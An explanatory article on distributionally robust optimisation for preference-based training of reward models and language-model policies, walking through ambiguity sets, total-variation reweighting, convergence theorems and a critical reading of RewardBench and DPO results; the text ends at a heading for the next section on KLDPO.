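# Distributionally robust optimisation over preference data: training reward models and policies against the worst plausible shift

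## Preference data, the training loss and the ambiguity set

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of training a model for use on data that may differ from its training data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples, whereas DRO minimises the worst average loss over a set of data distributions near the training data. Since 2024 several research groups have applied DRO to language models at the stage where people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. They do this because preferences vary. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) list region, demography, linguistic habits and social trends among the sources of variation, and warn that a model fitted to one fixed dataset may fail badly with users whose preferences differ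 from those in the data.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is much older than language models. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a news vendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. DRO combines ideas from two other approaches. Stochastic programming assumes the probability distribution is known and optimises the average outcome. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and prepares for the worst outcome in a set, which can make its decisions too cautious to be useful. DRO optimises the average outcome under the worst distribution in a set. Early work used sets of all distributions with a given mean or variance, which included many implausible ones. From 2013, researchers turned to sets that contain only distributions close to an observed dataset, and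 all the work on preference data builds on sets of this kind.

### From comparisons to a loss

To collect preference data, a developer takes a prompt $x$ and samples two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, usually from a model that has already learned to follow instructions from written examples. An annotator then marks the answer they prefer. The prompt, the two answers and this label form a preference pair, in which $y^+$ usually denotes the preferred answer and $y^-$ the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists expert raters, AI feedback and automatic task verifiers as sources of labels alongside lay annotators. It adds that the choice of answers limits what the labels can teach. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may convey a preferred format or when to refuse, but little about subtle errors of fact.

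The standard statistical account of these labels is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are each preferred with probability one half. An answer that leads by 1 is preferred with probability of about 73%, and one that leads by 2 with probability of about 88%. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no absolute meaning.

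People depart from this model in ways that matter for robustness. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and annotators who have different tastes. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the first of two answers and 30% prefer the second. A single score can only express this as a gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and if later users split 30 to 70, the right gap for them is −0.85. The dataset may not even reveal that two camps exist. The same work cites a proof that, when annotators differ, no finite set of pairwise comparisons identifies the mix of types among them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels come from people who had no settled view until they were asked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the effect of instructions,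 cultural context and time pressure, so a change in working conditions could alter the labels even if nobody's tastes changed.

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference pairs to give each answer a score. With parameters $\phi$, its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded labels under Bradley–Terry:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

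This is logistic regression on score differences. The next step uses the scores to train the policy, meaning the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers to a prompt. The developer looks for the policy that earns high scores without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which training started:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

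KL measures how far one distribution is from another (formula below), and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its optimum has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$, and the exponential makes it sensitive to small differences in reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^5$, or about 148. Small mistakes in the reward model can therefore become large ones in the policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes this point about errors in how training aggregates people's preferences.

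Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its derivation solves the closed form for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)/\beta = \log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Bradley–Terry only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy parameters $\theta$ alone:

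$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

The margin $m_\theta$ is positive when the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference, by more than that of the rejected one. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Both losses are plain averages over the dataset, so a kind of prompt or person that makes up 2% of the pairs has 2% of the weight, which is the weakness that DRO addresses.

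### Three places where the data can shift

Write $s = +1$ if the annotator prefers $y_1$ and $s = -1$ if they prefer $y_2$. The distribution that generates the data then splits into three factors, one each for prompts, answer pairs and labels:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, s) = P(x)\; P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P(s \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use this factorisation to separate different kinds of shift. For example, a firm building a cooking assistant might collect its comparisons one spring from home cooks in the United States. In its data, 80% of the prompts are requests for recipes and 20% are questions about how to store food.

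In December people have leftovers, and storage questions rise to 40% of prompts. This is prompt shift, which statisticians call covariate shift. The mix of prompts changes, but people's judgements on each prompt stay the same.

Later the firm replaces its model with one that writes longer answers. Users ask the same questions, but the pairs of answers they would now compare are unlike any in the data. Training alone causes this shift, since every update to the policy changes its answers. Jian and Yang still hold this factor fixed, reasoning that an existing dataset comes with its answer pairs already chosen.

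Then the firm opens in Germany. A cook there asks for a sponge cake recipe and sees the same two answers the American annotators saw, one in cups and one in grams. Most of the Americans chose cups, but most Germans choose grams. This is label shift, a change in how likely people are to prefer one answer over another for the same prompt. In classification textbooks, label shift instead means a change in how common each label is while the inputs belonging to each label look the same. In that terminology, the German example is closer to concept shift.

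### The robust objective

Let $z$ stand for a whole preference pair and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss. The training data define the nominal distribution $\hat P$, which gives each of the $n$ recorded pairs a weight of $1/n$. DRO replaces the average under $\hat P$ with

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \,:\, D(Q,\hat P)\, \le\, \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between two distributions and $\rho$ is the radius. The distributions $Q$ that satisfy the constraint form the ambiguity set, or ball. The inner maximisation finds the distribution in the ball on which the current model does worst, and the outer minimisation improves the model against it. The worst distribution depends on $\theta$, so it changes during training. With $\rho = 0$, the ball contains only $\hat P$ and the objective is the ordinary average loss. Increasing $\rho$ cannot lower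 the worst-case loss.

The model's average loss in use cannot exceed the worst-case loss from training, provided that the distribution it meets lies inside the ball. The objective gives no bound for distributions outside it. The guarantee therefore depends on which distributions the ball contains, and Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the type of ball determines this as much as its size does. The ball represents uncertainty about the data distribution. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, instead address uncertainty about a fitted reward, by subtracting from each answer's estimated score a penalty that is larger for answers with few comparisons.

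### Four distances

Three of the four distances in use belong to one family, the f-divergences. They compare the two probabilities of each point $z$ by their ratio:

$$D_f(Q,\hat P) = \sum_z \hat P(z)\, f\!\left(\frac{Q(z)}{\hat P(z)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$, so that equal probabilities contribute nothing. The choice of $f$ fixes the member of the family.

Total variation takes $f(t) = \tfrac12|t-1|$:

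$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,\hat P) = \tfrac12 \sum_z \big|Q(z) - \hat P(z)\big|.$$

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, and it runs from 0 to 1.

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence takes $f(t) = t\log t - t + 1$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P) = \sum_z Q(z)\log\frac{Q(z)}{\hat P(z)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, with the average taken under $Q$. For preference data, the divergence between two joint distributions is the sum of the divergence between their prompts, the average divergence between their answer pairs and the average divergence between their labels. A single KL ball around the whole dataset therefore limits the total of all three kinds of shift, and the inner maximisation can divide that total among them in whatever way raises the loss most.

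The chi-square divergence takes $f(t) = (t-1)^2$:

$$\chi^2(Q,\hat P) = \sum_z \frac{\big(Q(z) - \hat P(z)\big)^2}{\hat P(z)}.$$

The chi-squared divergence squares the relative change in each point's weight, so it penalises a few large changes more than many small ones. Kuhn and colleagues report that training against the worst distribution in a chi-squared ball is closely linked to adding a penalty on the variance of the loss.

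The Wasserstein distance works on another principle. It asks for a ground cost $d(z,z')$, the price of moving one data point to another, and then takes the cheapest plan for turning one distribution into the other:

$$W_p(Q,\hat P) = \left(\min_{\gamma} \sum_{z,z'} \gamma(z,z')\, d(z,z')^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

The plan $\gamma(z,z')$ specifies how much probability moves from $z'$ to $z$, and its marginals must be $\hat P$ and $Q$. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare moving probability this way to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. The order $p$ is usually 1 or 2. Xu and colleagues omit the outer root from the distance, so for $p$ above 1 a radius in their notation bounds the $p$-th power of the distance defined here.

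The cooking assistant example shows how these measures differ. The comparison uses only the topic of each prompt. In the first shift below, storage questions rise from 20% to 40% of prompts. In the second, questions about allergies, which are absent from the data, reach 5%, and recipes fall from 80% to 75%. The Wasserstein distance is assumed to have order 1 and a transport cost of 0.5 between any two topics.

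| Distance from the training data | Storage questions double | Allergy questions appear |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| KL | 0.10 | infinite |
| Chi-square | 0.25 | infinite |
| Wasserstein | 0.10 | 0.025 |

The second change is infinitely far away under KL and chi-square, although it seems no more drastic than the first. The figures also show that a radius of 0.1 means something different for each distance, so radii from different methods are not directly comparable.

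### Reweighting examples or moving them

Where $\hat P(z) = 0$ and $Q(z)$ is positive, the ratio is infinite, and the term in the sum becomes $Q(z)$ times the limit of $f(t)/t$ for large $t$. For KL and chi-square this limit is infinite, which makes the divergence infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains a distribution with any weight on a point outside the data. For total variation the limit is one half, so a ball of finite radius can contain such distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) says that total variation can both "suppress" scenarios and "pop" them into existence, whereas KL can only suppress them. This difference seldom matters in practice because, according to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the literature uses a restricted total-variation ball, which by definition excludes any distribution with weight outside the data.

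For a finite dataset, training against one of these balls means reweighting the recorded pairs. Reweighting can raise the share of storage questions from 20% to 40%, but it cannot add allergy questions to a dataset that has none. The robust objective therefore gives no protection to a group or topic with no examples, however large the radius, and any good performance there has to come from ordinary generalisation. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object to KL and chi-square balls because this restriction excludes too many of the distributions that matter.

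The same limit applies to labels, where it is easier to overlook. Under Bradley–Terry both labels always have some probability, so a KL ball around the true population contains distributions in which more people prefer the metric recipe. But the dataset usually holds each answer pair once, with one label. The same pair with the opposite label then has zero weight, so distributions in a KL ball around the dataset cannot include it. They can only give more weight to other pairs in which an annotator chose the metric recipe. Reweighting therefore covers label shift only to the extent that the data already contains dissenting judgements.

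A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that put probability on examples absent from the data. In a minimal example from Zhu and colleagues, one distribution puts all its probability on a point $x$ and the other puts all of it on a different point $y$. The KL divergence between them is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is $d(x,y)$. The ground cost determines how much the distance grows when a recipe prompt in the data is moved to an allergy prompt that isn't there, or when a label is flipped. It is a modelling choice with large effects. If the ground cost is 1 between any two different points, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. Jian and Yang use this cost for groups of users, which have no natural order or geometry.

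A ground cost is hard to choose for text. The natural candidate is the distance between embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent text, but Dong warns that a transport cost may not reflect what people regard as similar. "Is this safe to eat after two days?" and "Is this safe to eat after ten days?" differ by one word, yet the better answer to one may be the worse answer to the other. If a shift within the transport ball changes the first prompt to the second but keeps the old label, the model trains on a judgement that no annotator made and most would reject. The narrowness of the f-divergence ball is an advantage here, because every example in it has a label that an annotator gave. However, it cannot cover cases missing from the data, which the transport ball represents with invented examples whose quality depends on the ground cost.

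### A batch of four pairs

A batch of four preference pairs with DPO losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.0 illustrates the reweighting. A loss of $\ell$ means that the policy's implied probability for the recorded label is $e^{-\ell}$, which also determines the margin.

| Pair | Loss | Probability of the recorded label | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
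| 3 | 0.7 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.14 | −1.85 | 0.25 |

The mean loss is 0.8. Ordinary DPO gives the four pairs equal weight in this mean, but they affect the model's update unequally. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude one minus the probability of the recorded label. This is 0.86 for pair 4 and 0.10 for pair 1, so the loss is already about nine times as sensitive to pair 4's margin as to pair 1's.

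A robust objective replaces the equal weights with worst-case weights, which maximise the average loss within the ambiguity set. For a ball that only reweights the pairs, this worst-case average is 0.8 when the radius is zero and can rise to at most 2.0, when all the weight is on pair 4. How it rises with the radius depends on the f-divergence. A Wasserstein ball can give a value above 2.0 because it also allows a pair to move to a point where the loss is higher than any in the batch.

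Whether pair 4 should get extra weight depends on why its loss is high, which the value 2.0 doesn't show. The pair may come from the one German cook in the sample, in which case the firm needs the extra weight before it opens in Germany. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button. The label may also be due to chance, since a label like this one turns up about one time in seven if the policy's probabilities are correct. Dong lists systematically wrong preference labels among the limits of robust DPO. The worst-case weights rise with the loss whatever its cause, so a wrong label with a high loss gets extra weight too.

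## Reward models, PPO and DPO trained under a total-variation ball

Under total variation, the worst-case reweighting of a batch takes weight from the pairs with the lowest losses and gives all of it to the pair with the highest loss. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply this reweighting to reward models, policies trained against a reward model, and DPO. They wanted robustness to new prompts with minimal changes to existing training code, and their method adds one calculation per batch.

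### One training step

For a reward model, each iteration has three steps.

1. Draw a minibatch of $n$ preference pairs at random and compute the loss $\ell_i$ of each pair under the current model.
2. Find the worst-case weights for the batch, within a total-variation ball around equal weights:
$$q^\star = \arg\max_{q\,:\,\mathrm{TV}(q,\,1/n)\,\le\,\rho}\; \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i.$$
3. Compute the weighted gradient $\sum_i q_i^\star \nabla \ell_i$ and move the parameters a small step against it.

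Ordinary training is the same procedure without step 2. Robust DPO uses the full procedure, with the DPO loss in place of the reward model's loss.

For the batch with losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.0, a radius of 0.25 lets a quarter of the total weight move. The worst-case shift moves it from pair 1 to pair 4, so the weights become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The loss is $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 2.0 = 1.275$, compared with a plain average of 0.8.

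| Radius | Weights of pairs 1 to 4 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.990 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.275 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 1.675 |
| 0.75 or more | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.000 |

The worst-case loss also has a closed form:

$$\rho \cdot \big(\text{highest loss}\big) + (1-\rho)\cdot\big(\text{mean loss of the worst } 1-\rho \text{ of the batch}\big).$$

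With $\rho = 0.25$ this is $0.25 \times 2.0 + 0.75 \times 1.033$, which again gives 1.275. The first term makes total variation unusual among the f-divergences, because a single pair gains a share $\rho$ of the weight however large the batch is.

The radii in the experiments are therefore more drastic than they look. Mandal and colleagues trained their reward models with 16 pairs per device. If each device computes its own weights, $\rho = 0.2$ removes the three easiest pairs from the batch and raises the hardest pair's weight from 6% to about 26%. At $\rho = 0.4$ the hardest pair has 46% of the weight. At $\rho = 1$ the update depends only on that pair, even if its label is wrong.

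### Which shifts the ball covers

Mandal and colleagues describe their goal as robustness to prompt shift, but in the reward model and DPO steps the ball is around the distribution of whole preference pairs. The weight of a pair depends on its loss, which depends on both the prompt and the label. A ball for prompt shift alone would weight each prompt by its average loss over all the labels people might give it. A dataset with one label per prompt doesn't have enough labels to compute that average.

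The policy step does restrict the ball to prompts. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{D\,:\,\mathrm{TV}(D,\hat P)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[ r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $D$ and $\hat P$ are distributions over prompts. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in the batch, the reward model scores it, and the prompts with the lowest penalised scores get the extra weight. The theory uses natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each update by how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. In the experiments Mandal and colleagues switched to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the more common algorithm for training language models against a reward model.

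PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict how much reward the policy will earn. The difference between actual and predicted reward is the advantage, and PPO raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage. Mandal and colleagues tried multiplying the rewards or advantages by the worst-case weights, and separately tried multiplying the policy loss by them. They kept the scaled advantages, which did slightly better in single runs. PPO's policy loss is proportional to the advantage, so the two versions should give nearly the same results unless another part of the code also uses the scaled values. Yet at $\rho = 0.8$ they scored 61.0% and 51.9% on the same test, which suggests that single PPO runs vary a lot.

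Bradley–Terry scores have no absolute level, which creates a further difficulty for the robust policy step. A reward model could score every answer about allergies five points lower than every answer about recipes and fit the data equally well. This does not affect ordinary policy optimisation, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change which answer is best. The robust version compares scores between prompts, so it would move weight to the allergy questions even if the policy already answered them as well as it could. The choice of worst prompts therefore depends partly on score levels that the preference data do not determine. Later methods for robust policy updates also start from a learned reward, but they change the update itself.

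### The convergence theorems

Mandal and colleagues prove a theorem for each of the three algorithms. The reward model theorem assumes a score that is linear in fixed features of the prompt and answer. The DPO theorem assumes a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of an answer is linear in such features, apart from the normalising constant. Both losses are then convex, and the theorems apply to the average of the parameters over all iterations. The number of iterations must grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case loss, and the size of each minibatch must grow at the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The total number of pairs therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many pairs.

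For the policy step, again with a log-linear policy, the number of iterations grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but the minibatch size must grow as $1/\varepsilon^4$. This result holds for the final policy instead of an average, but it needs more assumptions. The rewards must be bounded, the current policy must overlap with the best one, the matrix that rescales the updates must stay invertible, and every prompt in every minibatch must keep a weight of at least some positive $q_{\min}$. Total variation breaks the last assumption as soon as $\rho$ reaches $1/n$, because the easiest prompt then loses all its weight, as pair 1 did in the example. With 16 prompts per minibatch, this happens at a radius of about 0.06, and with larger minibatches it happens at a smaller radius.

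The other two theorems have a more serious problem. They depend on a lemma that bounds the bias, which is how far the worst-case loss in a minibatch falls below the worst-case loss for the full distribution. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) proved bounds of this kind in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* for chi-square balls and for conditional value at risk, the mean loss of the worst fraction of the data. Mandal and colleagues extend the argument to total variation, with a bound of $3B(1+2\rho)\sqrt{(4+\log n)/n}$ for losses of at most $B$.

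A small example contradicts that bound. Suppose one pair in a million has a loss of 1, all others have a loss of 0, and the radius is 0.2. The worst distribution in the ball puts just over 0.2 of its weight on the rare pair, so the true worst-case loss is about 0.2. About 99% of minibatches of 10,000 pairs miss the rare pair and so have a worst-case loss of zero. The average worst-case loss over minibatches is therefore about 0.002, which is 0.198 below the true value, but the lemma allows a gap of at most 0.153. The mistake is in a step that bounds the root mean square of the reweighting by its mean, because the root mean square is always at least as large as the mean. A chi-square ball limits the root mean square directly, so the original argument works there.

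This also matters for the argument that the method converges to a stationary point for neural reward models, where Mandal and colleagues cite the same lemma. It also means that the objective in the formulas differs from the one in the code. A ball of radius 0.2 around all 400,000 training pairs would put a fifth of the total weight on the single pair with the highest loss. The minibatch version gives that extra weight to the worst pair in each batch, so it is spread over roughly one pair in 16. This is a far more sensible way to train, but the guarantee for the large ball does not apply to it.

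### Reward models on RewardBench

Mandal and colleagues trained two small open models, Google's Gemma-2B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. They took the settings for the reward models from earlier work without further tuning. The main test was *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. A reward model is right if it scores the preferred answer higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

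The benchmark has four parts. Chat pairs a thorough, correct reply with a poorer one. Chat-Hard has trick questions and answers that differ subtly. Safety includes pairs in which a refusal should rank above harmful text, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code. The prompts and the sources of the answers and labels all differ from those in Unified-Feedback, so the benchmark does not isolate prompt shift.

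These are the results for Gemma, as percentages with standard errors over five runs:

| Radius | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
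| 0.6 | 82.3 ± 4.1 | 33.6 ± 4.2 | 58.2 ± 5.6 | 50.5 ± 5.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 75.4 ± 6.9 | 37.3 ± 4.0 | 56.5 ± 5.7 | 47.4 ± 7.7 | 54.1 ± 5.3 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 ± 12.2 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

Mandal and colleagues call 0.2 the best radius, which they could only have chosen by looking at these scores. At that radius, the average is 0.6 points higher than with ordinary training, about one standard error of the difference. Reasoning improves by 4.6 points, just under two standard errors. The clearest change is in Chat-Hard, which was already below chance and falls by another 2.5 points, about three and a half standard errors.

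Beyond $\rho = 0.2$ the scores fall sharply, and at $\rho = 1$ the average reward model does worse than chance. Mandal and colleagues attribute the decline to the very large class of shifts the model must withstand. A more direct cause seems to be the weighting, since one or two pairs dominate every batch at these radii. Training also becomes erratic. A standard error of 8.7 over five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19 points, so some runs must have produced a usable reward model while others failed.

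With Mistral, no radius improved the average score over ordinary training. The ordinary reward model averaged 79.3%, compared with 77.6% at $\rho = 0.1$, 78.8% at 0.2 and 69.1% at 0.4, each from a single run. At $\rho = 0.2$, the Reasoning score again rose, from 71.5% to 74.6%, and the Chat-Hard score again fell, from 61.4% to 56.1%.

Mandal and colleagues also tried a chi-square ball with Gemma, after removing hh-rlhf, a set of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, from the training data. In single runs, the average rose from 73.0% to 74.5% at a radius of 0.2 and fell to 56.5% at 0.4. (Their definition of chi-square includes a factor of one half; without it, these radii would be 0.4 and 0.8.) They also ran total variation on the same filtered data, so there are two ordinary reward models that should differ only by chance. These two differ by 1.2 to 2.2 points on the test sets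 other than RewardBench, and many of the reported gains from robust training are no larger than that.

### The gain on reasoning

Mandal and colleagues emphasise the improvement on reasoning most. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, they reported only single runs and named 0.4 as the best radius, with an average of 74.7% and a reasoning score of 76.3%. When they repeated the experiment five times, the means at that radius were 61.0% and 52.1%, so the original run was lucky.

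The later version still uses single runs to break down the reasoning score by subset, and its largest claimed gains come from that breakdown. Mandal and colleagues report gains of 23.4 points on mathematics and of 3.1, 2.4 and 5.5 points on three programming languages. Each gain is the best across six radii for that subset, with the radius at 0.4 for mathematics and at 0.6 or 0.8 for the programming languages. No single model achieved all four gains, and at each of these radii the average reasoning score over five runs is well below that of ordinary training.

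Mathematics makes up half of the reasoning score, and six programming languages share the other half. Separating the two shows where the gain arises.

| Reward model (single runs) | Mathematics | Code, mean of six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ordinary | 47.7 | 82.8 |
| Gemma, total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 61.7 | 83.9 |
| Gemma, total variation, ρ = 0.4 | 71.1 | 82.1 |
| Mistral, ordinary | 51.0 | 92.0 |
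| Mistral, total variation, ρ = 1 | 64.7 | 55.1 |
| Gemma without hh-rlhf, ordinary | 57.0 | 84.8 |
| Gemma without hh-rlhf, chi-square, ρ = 0.4 | 64.7 | 21.8 |

Nearly all of the gain is in mathematics. In the last row, the mathematics score rises by almost eight points, but the reward model also starts scoring buggy code above correct code about four times in five. It is hard to believe this model became better at reasoning. Leaving hh-rlhf out of the training data also raised the mathematics score by about nine points, without any robust training.

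The way *RewardBench* builds its mathematics pairs may explain the gain. Each pair contains a correct reference solution and a wrong one from a language model. *AceMath* (2024), a study of models for mathematical reasoning, reports that humans wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. It cites Kim and colleagues, who found that the human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. A reward model that learns to favour short, sparse answers could therefore score well without checking any mathematics. Kim and colleagues made a harder test in which GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution, which is then compared with nine wrong ones, and most reward models scored about 30% or less. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also takes both correct and incorrect solutions from models. Running the robust reward models on either test would show whether style accounts for the gain.

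Mandal and colleagues write that there is no obvious reason for distributional robustness to help with reasoning, and they leave the question to future work.

### Policies trained with PPO and DPO

For PPO, Mandal and colleagues used 5,000 examples from Unified-Feedback, and each run used a reward model trained at the same radius as the policy. For DPO, they used the full 400,000 pairs. They tested the policies on held-out Unified-Feedback data and on two outside sets, HHH Alignment (helpful, honest and harmless answers) and MT Bench (multi-turn questions). The table gives the Gemma results in per cent, with standard errors.

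| Radius | PPO, Unified-Feedback | PPO, HHH | PPO, MT Bench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH | DPO, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.8 ± 0.2 | 66.9 ± 0.5 | 59.9 ± 0.3 | 60.9 ± 0.02 | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 61.1 ± 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 59.8 ± 0.4 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 61.6 ± 1.0 | 61.3 ± 0.02 | 68.9 ± 0.2 | 61.9 ± 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 59.6 ± 0.2 | 66.2 ± 0.7 | 59.5 ± 0.4 | 61.7 ± 0.02 | 69.0 ± 0.0 | 62.5 ± 0.05 |
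| 0.4 | 59.9 ± 0.2 | 67.1 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.6 | 64.4 ± 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 67.9 ± 0.5 | 59.4 ± 0.2 | 63.8 ± 0.2 | 69.3 ± 0.3 | 64.1 ± 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 60.2 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 59.6 ± 0.4 | 64.4 ± 0.3 | 70.6 ± 0.4 | 63.5 ± 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 59.8 ± 0.1 | 66.4 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.2 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 2.6 | 62.5 ± 0.5 |

Robust PPO makes little difference. The best outside results are at $\rho = 0.1$, with gains of 1.2 and 1.7 points. Each gain is at most about two standard errors, and there were 18 comparisons. Oddly, policies trained at $\rho = 1$ score almost the same as the rest, even though reward models trained at that radius were on average worse than guessing. Either these runs used better-than-average reward models, or 5,000 examples were too few for the reward model to matter.

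With Mistral, robust PPO at $\rho = 0.1$ raised MT Bench from 31.3% to 57.8%. But the ordinary policy was below 50% on all three test sets, so this gain is measured against a run that had gone wrong. On *RewardBench*, a single run of robust PPO with Gemma at $\rho = 0.1$ raised the reasoning score by ten points. Mathematics rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, while code fell by about four points.

DPO gives the best evidence for the method. The gain on MT Bench at $\rho = 0.4$ is 3.3 points, well over three standard errors, and the gain on HHH at $\rho = 0.8$ is 1.4 points. Scores also rise in single runs with Mistral at $\rho = 0.4$, from 75.5% to 80.6% on HHH and from 67.7% to 72.1% on MT Bench.

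However, robust DPO also improves accuracy on Unified-Feedback, the distribution it trained on, from 60.9% to 64.5%. Minimising the worst-case loss normally worsens performance on the training distribution in return for protection against shift. This gain is as large as the gain on unfamiliar data, so better learning in general could explain both.

Ordinary DPO probably had room to improve, since it ran for one epoch and reached 60.9% on a test set where an ordinary reward model built on the same Gemma model reached 76.5%. Extra weight on the pairs that the policy ranks worst may simply have sped up its learning. The scoring may also have contributed. For *RewardBench*, Mandal and colleagues count a policy as correct if it gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, whereas DPO trains the change in those probabilities relative to the reference policy. If they scored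 the other test sets the same way, a policy could do better just by moving further from the reference. Training ordinary DPO for longer, or with a higher learning rate, would help to separate these effects from robustness, but they report no such run.

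## KLDPO: a KL ball around the whole preference dataset

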